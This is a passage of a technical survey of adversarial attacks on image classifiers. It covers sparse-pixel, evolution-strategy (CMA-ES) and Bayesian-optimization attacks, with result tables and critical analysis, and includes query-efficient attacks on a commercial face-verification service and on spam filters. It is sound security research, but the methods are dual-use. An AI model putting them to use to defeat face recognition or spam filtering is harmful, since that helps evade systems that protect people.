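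*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces a white-box attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), that combines Sparse-RS with gradients. The gradient influences which pixels to exchange and sets the new colors, but the attack keeps an exchange only if it reduces the margin. The table shows the percentage of all images that each network still classified correctly after 10,000 steps. The column for Sparse-PGD, a gradient attack, gives the better of two versions.

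| Network and training | Pixels changed | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, standard | 5 | 6.8 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, standard | 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet (Wang), against L∞ attacks | 20 | 5.8 | 8.7 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT transformer, against L∞ attacks | 20 | 16.3 | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, against sparse attacks (sTRADES) | 20 | 61.4 | 80.5 | 58.0 |
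| ImageNet, ResNet-50, standard | 50 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, XCiT transformer, against L∞ attacks | 50 | 40.3 | 30.5 | 26.4 |

Standard networks remain very vulnerable to a few changed pixels, and training against L∞ attacks gives little protection on CIFAR-10. Training against sparse attacks helps much more. On the sTRADES network, Sparse-RS finds many adversarial examples that Sparse-PGD misses, even though it never uses a gradient. On the XCiT transformers, Sparse-PGD is stronger. The columns don't represent equal computation, because a step of GRS or Sparse-PGD takes about three times as much computation as a Sparse-RS query.

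Gradients can be unreliable here because they describe only small changes, and setting a pixel to an extreme color is a large one. On nine CIFAR-10 networks trained against L∞ or L2 attacks, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On the sTRADES network, it was negative. Sparse-PGD accepts every step, so it has no protection against these errors. When GRS also accepted every step, the share of CIFAR-10 images still classified correctly rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points. Removing the gradient from a preliminary version of GRS weakened the attack by only 1.3 to 5.9 points.

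The ability to revise earlier choices may matter too. *GreedyPixel* (2025) describes an attack that sets pixels one at a time, in an order it computes from the original image. On the CIFAR-10 networks trained against L∞ or L2 attacks, it left 48% to 69% of images correctly classified at 20 pixels, compared with 3% to 12% for GRS.

Much less is known about how current networks respond to changes in a single pixel. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies, most of which used older convolutional networks and small images. Almost none gave standardized results for vision transformers or for the image encoders of image-text models such as CLIP. Differential evolution was the most common search method, but the studies differed too much in their networks, images and tests to establish that it was the best.

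### Proving that no attack exists

An adversarial change may exist even when a search fails to find one. A verifier can rule this out by analyzing the network mathematically. For a one-pixel attack, it can take each pixel position and try to prove that no color there changes the label. A CIFAR-10 image needs 1,024 such proofs, which cover the intermediate colors that enumeration misses.

When an attacker can change several pixels, up to a limit of t, there are too many combinations to check separately. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) groups pixels into larger blocks, chosen so that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one block. If the verifier proves that the label stays the same even when all the pixels in a block change together, every smaller set inside that block is also safe. If the proof fails, the method divides the block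 into smaller ones. According to *FocusBranch* (2026), blocks of only t pixels go to an exact solver. *FocusBranch* proposes a different search that adds one pixel at a time.

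## CMA-ES and other evolution strategies

Differential evolution takes its step sizes from the spread of its population. An evolution strategy instead draws candidates from a probability distribution and adjusts the distribution's center and width based on the results. Covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) also adjusts the distribution's shape. In 2019, CMA-ES slightly outperformed the strongest earlier score-based attack on Inception-v3, but a calculation from its default settings suggests that adapting the shape contributed almost nothing to that result.

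### One parent and one child

The simplest version, the (1+1) strategy, keeps a single perturbation m and creates one child per generation:

m′ = m + σX,

where X is a random vector and σ is the step size. If the child is at least as good as m, it replaces m and σ doubles. Otherwise, σ shrinks by a factor of 2^(1/4). One success thus cancels four failures, and the step size settles where about one child in five succeeds. Apart from this adjustment, the method is a random search.

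X usually comes from a Gaussian distribution. The Cauchy variant draws each value from a Cauchy distribution instead, which has much heavier tails. A standard Gaussian value lies more than 5 from zero about once in 1.7 million draws, and a standard Cauchy value about once in eight. A child can therefore move some tiles a long way while barely changing others. *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* combines this variant with the tanh encoding. Long steps are useful there because the corners of the L∞ box lie infinitely far away.

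### How CMA-ES works

CMA-ES draws λ samples per generation from a Gaussian with mean m, step size σ and covariance matrix C. The matrix sets how far samples tend to spread in each direction and which values tend to change together. Each generation has five steps:

1. Draw random vectors y₁ to y_λ from N(0, C) and query the classifier with each perturbation m + σyₖ.
2. Sort the samples by margin, so that y₁ now belongs to the best one.
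3. Move the mean toward the better half: m ← m + σ Σ wᵢyᵢ. The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and fall with rank.
4. Update the covariance matrix: C ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ)C + c₁ppᵀ + c_μ Σ wᵢyᵢyᵢᵀ.
5. Update the step size: σ ← σ · exp[(c_σ/d_σ)(‖q‖/E − 1)].

In step 4, the last term increases the variance along the directions of this generation's best samples. The vector p is a sum of the mean's past moves in which older moves count less. The middle term uses p to increase the variance along the direction the search has been moving. The learning rates c₁ and c_μ set how quickly new information replaces old.

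In step 5, q is a similar sum, rescaled to remove the effect of C, and E is the length q would have if successive moves were unrelated. The step size σ grows when q is longer than E, because successive moves point in similar directions, and shrinks when q is shorter, because they cancel one another. The constants c_σ and d_σ control how quickly σ changes.

Learning the covariance matrix C helps most when the objective has a long, narrow ridge. The sampling distribution can then stretch along the ridge, whereas most samples from a round distribution would miss it. But C has n² entries for n variables. For the 268,203 values of an Inception-v3 input, storing it would take about 575 gigabytes at 8 bytes per entry. Diagonal CMA-ES stores only the n variances, so it can learn how much to change each tile but not that two tiles should change together.

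### What ranks gain and lose

CMA-ES uses the margins only to rank the samples, so replacing the margin with any increasing function of it doesn't affect the search. A target-class probability gives the same result as its logarithm, whereas ZOO needed the logarithm. Ranking also prevents a single extreme score from dominating an update. But if a service rounds its scores, many samples may tie, and the ranking then carries little information.

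Sorting also discards how much better one sample is than another, but this loss is small when the margin is nearly linear. With 30 samples, weights based only on rank can produce an average step 96% as well aligned with the gradient as the step from weights proportional to the margins. This requires negative weights for the worse half of the samples. The standard CMA-ES weights ignore that half when moving the mean, which lowers the figure to 67%.

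The form of NES that Ilyas and colleagues used also samples around a mean, but it keeps σ and C fixed and weights every sample by its score. Meunier and colleagues describe both CMA-ES and the (1+1) strategy as natural evolution strategies in a broader sense, because their updates act as gradient steps on the parameters of the sampling distribution. Both strategies use ranks, so they improve a quantile of the objective rather than its average. *Theoretical foundation for CMA-ES from information geometric perspective* (2012) analyzes a simplified CMA-ES that omits the separate step size and the running sums p and q, which follow less directly from the gradient view.

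### Results on Inception-v3

Meunier and colleagues tested these strategies with tiled perturbations under an L∞ limit of 0.05. All the attacks except the parsimonious one used 50 tiles. The untargeted tests used 10,000 images with up to 10,000 queries each, and the targeted tests used 1,000 images with up to 100,000 queries each. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average and median query counts, which appear to cover only successful attacks.

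| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Full CMA-ES | 99.2%, 630, 259 | 100%, 6,662, 4,692 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 98.7%, 623, 191 | 94.0%, 6,768, 3,797 |
| Cauchy (1+1) | 97.3%, 510, 63 | 83.2%, 9,789, 6,049 |
| Gaussian (1+1) | 92.8%, 661, 66 | Not reported |
| Differential evolution | 76.0%, 699, 149 | Not reported |
| Independent random samples | 38.2%, 527, 5 | Not reported |
| Parsimonious attack | 98.4%, 702, 222 | 100%, 7,184, 5,116 |
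| Bandit attack | 95.1%, 995, 249 | 92.5%, 25,341, 18,053 |

Full CMA-ES has a small advantage over the parsimonious attack, which searches over blocks set to +ε or −ε. Another table in the same paper lists the parsimonious attack with a 98.5% success rate and an average of 722 queries, so its average differs by 20 queries between the two tables. At a limit of 0.01, the two attacks have almost identical success rates, 80.4% and 80.3%.

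Independent random sampling neither moves its center nor adapts its step size. The Gaussian (1+1) strategy does both with a single parent and succeeds more than twice as often, so building on earlier progress accounts for most of the improvement. The Cauchy distribution adds another 4.5 percentage points, and full CMA-ES adds 1.9 more. The strategies differ more in targeted attacks, where the Cauchy (1+1) strategy fails on about one image in six.

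The choice of objective matters about as much. The table's results use cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the correct class (or of the target class, in targeted attacks). When Meunier and colleagues used a margin between probabilities instead, the success rate of the untargeted Cauchy (1+1) strategy rose to 98.8%, with an average of 347 queries, and that of full CMA-ES rose to 99.4%, with an average of 491.

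### Could CMA-ES have learned a useful covariance matrix?

The paper apparently counts tiles per side, since it uses up to 32 on CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide. Fifty tiles then means 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500 variables, so C has about 56 million entries, about 28 million of them distinct because C is symmetric.

Meunier and colleagues kept the default settings of Nevergrad, an optimization library. The standard default population size is 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋, which gives 30 samples for 7,500 variables. At that size, the average of 630 queries covers only 21 generations, and the median of 259 covers fewer than nine.

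*CMA-ES with Two-Point Step-Size Adaptation* (2008) gives the usual default learning rates:

c₁ = 2 / [(n + 1.3)² + μ_eff],

c_μ = 2(μ_eff − 2 + 1/μ_eff) / [(n + 2)² + μ_eff].

The effective number of samples in the average is μ_eff = 1/Σ wᵢ², about 8.6 for the standard weights and a population of 30. Both rates fall as 1/n² because the matrix has roughly n² entries to learn. The diagonal version has far fewer, so it can multiply both rates by (n + 2)/3, about 2,500 here.

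| | Full matrix | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| c_μ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Weight of new information after 21 generations | 0.0006% | 1.4% |
| After 222 generations (average targeted success) | 0.006% | 14% |
| After 3,333 generations (targeted budget) | 0.09% | 90% |

These percentages understate the effect along particular directions, because each selected sample adds all its variance along a single line. In 7,500 dimensions, the squared length of a sample is about 7,500, so each generation's best sample raises the variance along its own direction by about 0.04%. Even if every selected sample in all 21 generations pointed the same way, the variance along that line would rise by only about 4%. The actual rise is smaller, because random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

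The moves of the mean have longer to accumulate in an average targeted attack, but a rough calculation for a linear margin still gives a stretch of less than 1% along any direction. Only runs that came close to the 100,000-query limit could have stretched the distribution noticeably, and only in a few directions.

Covariance learning therefore can't explain the success of full CMA-ES at these settings. The attack in effect sampled from an isotropic Gaussian, adapted the step size, and averaged the best samples. Averaging probably helps because the selected samples share a small component along the gradient, while their other components partly cancel. In a linear model with the same number of queries, CMA-ES gains about 20% more margin than the (1+1) strategy for a given amount of movement in directions that don't affect the margin.

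The diagonal version could learn faster but succeeded less often, which also suggests that adapting the distribution's shape was not the main advantage. The untargeted medians of 191 and 259 queries are too far apart for such small changes in C to explain. The two programs probably differed in something else, such as step-size or population settings.

### Comparisons in the same search space

In *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021) compared three evolution strategies. They used a 32 × 32 grid with three color channels, nearest-neighbor enlargement and up to 10,000 queries. The table gives success rates.

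| Classifier and attack | (1+1) | NES | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, untargeted, ε = 0.05 | 69.5% | 86.9% | 98.9% |
| ResNet-50, untargeted, ε = 0.05 | 70.7% | 89.8% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, untargeted, ε = 0.01 | 22.1% | 35.7% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, targeted | 6.2% | 4.2% | 77.1% |

CMA-ES has a large lead, but the other two attacks look weak. NES used a population of one, whereas Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries for each gradient estimate. On ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, the (1+1) strategy's successes took an average of only 88.5 of the 10,000 available queries, so it evidently either succeeded early or stopped making progress. One possible cause is that the initial noise had a standard deviation of 1, while the attack clipped perturbations to ±0.05. If the strategy clips only the image and not the stored values, most small steps have no effect. In tests by Meunier and colleagues,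 the Cauchy (1+1) strategy fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images at the same limit.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that CMA-ES may have done better because it uses a population, and they call for further tests. Covariance learning is again unlikely to be the reason. At ε = 0.05 on ResNet-50, CMA-ES averaged about 12 generations of 25 samples. At the default learning rates, that replaces roughly 0.002% of the starting covariance matrix. The median was 21 queries, which is within the first generation, before any update.

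CMA-ES doesn't always perform best. In attacks that directly perturbed all the pixel values of CIFAR-10 images, Roith and colleagues found that consensus-based optimization, in which candidates drift toward a weighted average of the group, needed fewer queries than NES or diagonal CMA-ES. *Optimistic Gradient Learning with Hessian Corrections for High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization* (2025) reports an ImageNet test in which CMA alone didn't reach a satisfactory adversarial example, but worked better as a fast start for a method that learns a model of the gradient.

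### Attacking face recognition with labels alone

Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) attack face-recognition systems in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, using the same kind of objective that Occam later used for speech. The search starts from an image that already fools the classifier and moves toward the original.

Their attack is a (1+1) version of CMA-ES with a diagonal matrix. It searches a 45 × 45 grid with three color channels, or 6,075 values:

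1. Draw a random step from N(0, σ²C), with σ equal to 1% of the current distance to the original.
2. Keep one twentieth of the values and set the rest to zero. Values with larger variances in C have a higher chance of selection.
3. Enlarge the step to image size and add a small move toward the original.
4. Accept the result if it still fools the classifier and lies closer to the original. After each success, update C.

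The attack needs the pull toward the original because a random step in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to that direction and so increases the distance. Without the pull, a step that changed all 37,632 values of a face image at this step size would reduce the distance only if its component toward the original were about 188 standard deviations above its mean. As in Occam, the attack adjusts the pull so that about one step in five succeeds.

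The following table shows the typical Euclidean length of a perturbation that prevents one system, SphereFace, from matching two photographs of the same person. The lengths are converted from the paper's average squared changes over 500 pairs.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal (1+1)-CMA-ES | 7.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Boundary attack | 29 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
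| Opt-attack | 21 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| Label-only NES | 73 | 30 | 17 |

On this system, the evolutionary attack has a large advantage at 10,000 queries, but the boundary attack nearly catches up by 100,000, so the evolutionary method mainly saves queries. The difference persists longer on ImageNet, where the boundary attack's untargeted perturbations of Inception-v3 are still about twice as long as the evolutionary attack's after 100,000 queries.

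In an ablation test, the smaller grid apparently accounts for most of the improvement. Without covariance learning, coordinate selection or the smaller grid, the typical length at 10,000 queries is 3.1. Covariance learning reduces it to 3.0. Choosing a subset of the values at random lowers it to 2.7, and using C to choose them lowers it to 2.5. The complete attack, which adds the smaller grid, reaches 1.1.

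This is better evidence about covariance learning than the results on Inception-v3, because here the matrix had enough updates to adapt. Dong and colleagues set the learning rate to 0.001, so if a fifth of 10,000 steps succeed, the 2,000 resulting updates replace about 86% of the starting matrix. The learned variances helped, but much less than the smaller search space did.

Dong and colleagues also attacked Tencent's commercial face-verification service, using ten pairs of photographs of different people and up to 10,000 queries per pair. They altered one photograph in each pair until the service matched it to the other person. Their method's root-mean-square change was about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 for both the boundary attack and Opt-attack. Label-only NES did not succeed within 10,000 queries.

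### Larger populations with labels alone

In *EvolBA*, Tajima and Ono (2024) apply diagonal CMA-ES to all 150,528 values of an ImageNet image. The attack starts at a point on the decision boundary, samples around it, and computes a direction from the samples' labels. Samples that fool the classifier get positive weights and the rest get negative ones, and the weights also depend on distance from the original image. The attack moves in that direction, then uses binary search to return to the boundary at a point closer to the original image. HopSkipJump, its main competitor, follows a similar cycle but estimates the direction as a gradient.

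The table shows average perturbation lengths for 50 images after 30,000 queries.

| Classifier | EvolBA | HopSkipJump | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 3.09 | 3.28 | 3.86 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.52 | 3.07 | 4.28 |
| Inception-v3 | 1.85 | 31.48 | 2.05 |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 3.08 | 3.37 | 3.65 |

HopSkipJump's result on Inception-v3 looks like a failure of that setup, since even the boundary attack's random walk reached 2.05. On the other three networks, HopSkipJump was ahead at 10,000 queries, but EvolBA later overtook it on two of them.

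EvolBA can also start by replacing the image's fine detail with that of a fractal pattern. On VGG19, this reduced the perturbation's length after 2,000 queries from 20.3 to 15.7, but the difference had almost disappeared by 30,000 queries.

In a preliminary test on ten images, Tajima and Ono varied the learning rate c_μ from 0.00001 to 0.4. At the lowest rate, the c_μ term could replace less than 1% of the starting matrix during a run, while at 0.1 it would replace most of the matrix about every ten generations. The average perturbation length stayed between 2.19 and 2.48, with no clear trend. Such a small difference across a wide range of rates suggests that learning the variances was not important to the attack.

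*Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026) introduced DACES, which runs diagonal CMA-ES with a population of about 23. It starts at the original image and widens the sampling distribution each generation until a sample fools the classifier. To save queries, it then checks only the sample closest to the original, later about 30% of the population, and finally every sample once most of the leading ones have crossed the decision boundary. This allows 80% more generations for the same query budget.

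The next table shows the average perturbation length over a full run of 30,000 queries, which is the paper's area-under-the-curve score divided by 30,000. Lower is better. The ImageNet average covers seven networks, three of them trained to resist attacks, and the CIFAR-100 average covers four.

| Attack | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT, ImageNet | ImageNet average | CIFAR-100 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
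| DACES, nearest-neighbor enlargement on ImageNet | 3.6 | 7.1 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| HopSkipJump | 4.1 | 7.3 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| CGBA (searches along curved paths) | 12.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.1 |
| Triangle Attack | 6.4 | 12.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 |
| (1+1)-CMA-ES by Dong and colleagues | 7.1 | 12.7 | 8.5 | 3.0 |

DACES has the best average on ImageNet, but it performs best on only four of the seven networks, and those four are all ResNets. CGBA does much better than DACES on the vision transformer. DACES is third on CIFAR-100. The abstract's claim that DACES has the best average performance on the two datasets holds only if the average pools all eleven networks.

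DACES has a clearer advantage in running time. On ImageNet, it took an average of 25 seconds per image, compared with 75 for CGBA and about 300 for the (1+1)-CMA-ES attack. A graphics processor can classify many samples from one generation in parallel, while a (1+1) strategy needs the result of each query before it can generate the next candidate.

Duwe and colleagues also took the smallest perturbation that any of the five attacks found for each ImageNet image. These perturbations had an average length of 1.44, or 2.26 without DACES. DACES therefore found much closer adversarial examples than the other four attacks on at least some images, within the same budget. The comparison doesn't show whether those examples were of a different kind or whether the other attacks would have reached them with more queries.

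## Bayesian optimization when the classifier returns scores

Bayesian optimization keeps every query and its score, and fits a surrogate model to all of them before choosing the next query, whereas CMA-ES discards past queries after summarizing them in a mean, a step size and a covariance matrix. Bayesian optimization works well when the attack has only a few values to choose. Its benefit is harder to establish on ImageNet-sized problems. In one prominent result that allowed 200 queries per image, at least half of the successes came by the sixth query, before the surrogate could have learned much.

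### The Gaussian process

As before, z is the short vector that the attack searches and f(z) is the margin that results from the decoded perturbation. A Gaussian process needs a kernel, a function k(z, z′) that sets how strongly the margins at two points should be correlated. The attacks in this section mostly use the Matérn 5/2 kernel:

k(z, z′) = s² · (1 + √5·r + 5r²/3) · exp(−√5·r), where r² = Σᵢ (zᵢ − z′ᵢ)² / ℓᵢ².

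Here s² is the variance of the margin before any queries. The length scale ℓᵢ sets how far value i can move before the margin becomes mostly uncorrelated with the original margin. The correlation is 1 at r = 0, 0.52 at r = 1 and 0.14 at r = 2.

Suppose the attack has made n queries. Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values between the queried points, and k(z) the list of kernel values between a new point z and each of them. Let m be the margin expected before any queries, and y the list of observed margins minus m. The model then gives the margin at z a normal distribution with

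μ(z) = m + k(z)ᵀ K⁻¹ y,

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(z).

The prediction μ is m plus a weighted sum of past results. The matrix K⁻¹ stops several nearly identical queries from counting as separate evidence. The uncertainty σ is zero at queried points and rises toward s far from them. This method requires scores because, with labels alone, every observation would be the same until the attack succeeded.

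The attack usually chooses s and the length scales by maximizing the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the observed margins:

log p(y) = −½ yᵀK⁻¹y − ½ log|K| − (n/2) log 2π.

The first term favors models that fit the data, and the second penalizes models flexible enough to fit almost anything.

### Choosing the next query

Two acquisition functions are common. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a new query would beat the best margin so far, f*, counting a worse result as zero:

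EI(z) = (μ − f*) · Φ(u) + σ · φ(u), where u = (μ − f*)/σ.

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. The upper confidence bound simply adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction:

UCB(z) = μ + βσ.

A larger β makes the search explore more.

Consider a hypothetical attack that searches over a single value z, with m = −2, s = 1 and ℓ = 1. It has queried z = 0 and z = 1 and obtained margins of −3 and −1. Then y = (−1, 1), the off-diagonal entries of K are 0.52, and K⁻¹y = (−2.10, 2.10). The attack now compares two candidates.

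| | z = 1.5 | z = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with z = 0 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Correlation with z = 1 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Predicted margin μ | −0.85 | −1.54 |
| Uncertainty σ | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Expected improvement | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Upper confidence bound, β = 2 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Chance that the margin is positive | 5.4% | 5.3% |

For z = 1.5, the prediction is −2 + 2.10 × (0.83 − 0.28) = −0.85. Expected improvement selects this candidate, which is close to the best point. The upper confidence bound selects z = 2.5, where the model's prediction is less certain. The last row shows that the two candidates are about equally likely to end the attack. Both acquisition functions come from problems where the aim is to find the highest possible value, whereas an attack can stop at the first positive margin.

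### Why many dimensions and many queries both hurt

Random points are farther apart when there are more values. In a cube with sides of length 1, the squared distance between two random points averages D/6, where D is the number of values. With every length scale at 0.5, the Matérn correlation at that distance is 0.44 for 2 values, 0.009 for 20 and about 2 × 10⁻²² for 972. So when D is large, the model predicts the starting value m with the full uncertainty s almost everywhere, whatever the earlier queries returned.

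In *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) used a similar kernel and the same length scale to measure how many queries the model needs before it differs visibly from one with no correlations. It needed about 3,000 queries with 18 values, and 5,000 were not enough with 24.

They also proved that expected improvement does not respond to such a model by exploring. Instead, it queries close to the best point so far. If the best result is above m, and the new point correlates with at most one earlier query, its correlation ρ with the best point satisfies

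ρ · √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) ≥ (f* − m)/s.

ρ must be at least 0.54 if the best margin is one standard deviation above m, and at least 0.75 if it is two standard deviations above. The method turns into a local search that makes little use of its model.

Longer length scales would restore the correlations, but the fitting procedure may not find them. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi showed in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) that the gradient of the marginal likelihood vanishes when the starting length scales are too short. All the correlations are then so close to zero that a small change in length scale barely affects K.

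More queries provide more information, but they also make the model slower to fit. Exact fitting takes time proportional to n³, so a fit to 1,000 queries takes 125 times as long as a fit to 200. At 10,000 queries, the usual budget for untargeted ImageNet attacks, one fit takes 125,000 times as long as at 200, and K alone takes up about 800 megabytes. An attack that refits at regular intervals repeats this computation each time.

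### A spam filter with 57 features

Suya, Tian and colleagues introduced Bayesian optimization to this field in *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers* (2017), where they used it to attack spam filters. Their data describe each email by 57 numbers. They dropped the two integer features and searched the other 55, with the upper confidence bound as the acquisition function. The attack minimized the probability of the "spam" label while keeping the sum of the absolute changes to the features below a limit C.

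Against a neural network with C = 10, the attack needed an average of 16 queries, compared with more than 400 for random search. Suya and colleagues stopped Bayesian optimization after 50 queries but counted each failure as 500 queries, the limit for random search. An average of 16 therefore means that at most about 3% of the attacks failed. Most of the random searches probably failed, since their average was above 400 with a limit of 500.

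However, the random search was a weak baseline. It drew each candidate independently, with a total change just under C, and never built on earlier results. It also spread each change across the features, which is inefficient when the sum of absolute changes is limited. If the classifier's score were linear, the best attack would put the whole change into the most influential feature. With 55 features, that would move the score at least five times as far as a typical random change of the same total size. A random search that altered a few features at a time and kept the improvements would have been a stronger baseline.

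The attack produces a list of feature values, so the attacker still has to write a spam email with those values. The experiment shows that a surrogate model can guide a search over 55 values, more than the 20 or so that practitioners then considered comfortable.

### Four parameters of a noise pattern

*Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) reduced the search much further, to four parameters of a procedural noise function. Computer-graphics artists use procedural noise to generate textures such as clouds and marble from a few settings. The attack uses either Perlin or Gabor noise, and either type has four parameters. Perlin noise interpolates between random gradients on a grid. Its parameters here are two wavelengths, the number of layers of detail, and the frequency of a sine function that turns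 the result into sharp bands. Gabor noise adds up many copies of a small striped patch.

The attack adds the pattern to an image, with an L∞ limit of 16/255 (about 0.063), and uses expected improvement to choose the pattern's parameters. Co and colleagues used a sparse Gaussian process, an approximation that avoids the cubic growth in computing time of an exact one. They also tried 1,000 random parameter settings on every image. The table gives results for Inception-v3, and its query counts are means over successful attacks.

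| Attack | Query limit | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin, Bayesian optimization | 100 | 91.6% | 7.0 |
| Perlin, Bayesian optimization | 1,000 | 92.8% | 8.4 |
| Perlin, random parameters | 1,000 | 91.6% | 36.3 |
| Gabor, Bayesian optimization | 1,000 | 83.6% | 10.9 |
| Gabor, random parameters | 1,000 | 86.1% | 62.2 |
| Bandit attack | 1,000 | 73.6% | 224 |
| Bandit attack | 10,000 | 96.9% | 888 |

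Most of the advantage over the bandit attack comes from the noise patterns, since patterns with random parameters also beat the bandit attack at 1,000 queries. The median Perlin pattern caused Inception-v3 to misclassify 57.7% of all images, including most of the 22.3% that it got wrong without noise. A single query with a random pattern therefore fools the classifier on roughly 45% of the images that it originally classified correctly.

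Within this search space, the surrogate model cut the mean number of queries by a factor of four to six compared with random search. Co and colleagues calculated the expected number of random queries for each image by dividing 1,000 by the number of patterns that fooled the classifier. This gives 2 queries for an image that half the patterns work on and 1,000 for an image that only one works on, so the surrogate probably saved most of its queries on images that few patterns work on.

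Bayesian optimization did not find more adversarial examples than random parameters did. With Gabor noise, random parameters had a success rate 2.5 percentage points higher, so Bayesian optimization missed some settings that worked. Raising its query limit from 100 to 1,000 helped little with either kind of noise.

Co and colleagues also searched for a single Perlin pattern that would work on many images. Patterns optimized on training sets of 50 to 500 images caused errors on 70.2% to 72.9% of 5,000 other images. Bayesian optimization converged within 100 evaluations, each covering the whole training set. But 2% of random patterns also caused errors on at least 70.2% of images, so 100 random draws have an 87% chance of including at least one such pattern. For this task, keeping the best of 100 random patterns might have worked about as well.

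### Splitting the values into groups

Ru, Cobb and colleagues (2020), in *BayesOpt Adversarial Attack*, apply Bayesian optimization to targeted attacks on images, where random patterns rarely succeed. Their objective is the log-odds of the target class, which GenAttack also uses as its fitness. They use bilinear enlargement and the upper confidence bound with β = 2.

To cope with many values, they assume that the objective is a sum of separate functions, each of which depends on one group of values:

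f(z) = f₁(z in group 1) + f₂(z in group 2) + … + f_M(z in group M).

The kernel is then also a sum, with one term per group, so the attack can maximize the acquisition function in each group separately and join the results. On ImageNet, Ru and colleagues searched a 48 × 48 grid with three color channels, dividing its 6,912 values into 27 groups. Each group still contains 256 values, far more than a standard Gaussian process handles well.

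The attack has to decide which values to group together. There are far too many possible splits to compare, so every 40 queries it draws 20 at random and keeps the one with the highest marginal likelihood. Twenty random draws are unlikely to uncover a true grouping, if one exists, but the model may fit well without it. A linear function can be written as a sum over any grouping, so if the margin is close to linear, every split fits reasonably well. Splitting also shortens the distances that enter the kernel. With 27 groups, two random points are √27, or about 5.2, times closer within a group than in the whole space, which has much the same effect as a longer length scale.

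A second version keeps an ordinary Gaussian process but learns the grid size. Every 40 queries, it converts the past perturbations to each of several grid sizes, fits a model to each version, and continues with the grid whose model has the highest marginal likelihood. The conversion needs no new queries. Ru and colleagues found that the best grid size varied between images, and even between target classes for the same image.

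The table shows their results for 50 targeted attacks on ImageNet, each allowed up to 2,000 queries, and 450 on CIFAR-10, each allowed up to 1,000. Each cell gives the success rate and the median number of queries used in successful attacks. The L∞ limit on perturbations was 0.05.

| Attack | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Additive Gaussian process | 60%, 1,247 | 87%, 154 |
| Gaussian process, learned grid size | 32%, 922 | 87%, 159 |
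| Plain Gaussian process | 16%, 1,113 | 72%, 141 |
| GenAttack | 12%, 1,354 | 68%, 246 |
| AutoZOOM | 2%, 1,451 | 38%, 102 |

GenAttack used the same enlargement on ImageNet, so the search space doesn't explain its lower success rate there. The plain Gaussian process did not do meaningfully better than the genetic algorithm. Out of 50 images, the Gaussian process succeeded on eight (16%), the genetic algorithm on six (12%), and the additive model on 30.

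The gap between 60% and 12% makes the additive model's lead look larger than it is, because 2,000 queries is too few for GenAttack on most images. When Ru and colleagues let GenAttack continue, it reached 60% after 4,711 queries, about 2.4 times the 1,985 that the additive model needed.

On CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM has the lowest median query count in the table but succeeded on only 38% of attempts. The additive model had succeeded on about 43% of all attempts by its 154th query, more than AutoZOOM managed in 1,000. The 38% figure may understate AutoZOOM's performance, because AutoZOOM tries to reduce Euclidean length and Ru and colleagues discarded the successes that didn't meet their L∞ criterion.

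On CIFAR-10, learning the grid size helped the plain Gaussian process as much as using the additive model did, but on ImageNet it helped only about a third as much. For the additive model, Ru and colleagues compared choosing among random splits with a rule that grouped values by how much they had recently changed. In attacks on 20 images, choosing among random splits succeeded 94% of the time and the rule 87%. They didn't test a single fixed random split, which would have shown whether choosing the split matters.

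They acknowledge that their attacks need more computation than most alternatives, particularly as queries accumulate. The method makes sense when a query costs much more than the attacker's computing time.

### Two hundred queries on ImageNet

Shukla and colleagues searched over up to 972 values with an ordinary Gaussian process and expected improvement, then used nearest-neighbor enlargement to scale the perturbation to the image size. They ran untargeted attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images with an L∞ limit of 0.05. With a budget of 200 queries, their attack had the highest success rate on all three networks. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the mean and median number of queries for successful attacks.

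| Attack | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimization | 74.16%, 17, 6 | 81.60%, 13, 6 | 62.95%, 22, 6 |
| Parsimonious attack | 72.26%, 79, 73 | 70.75%, 80, 73 | 60.16%, 84, 74 |
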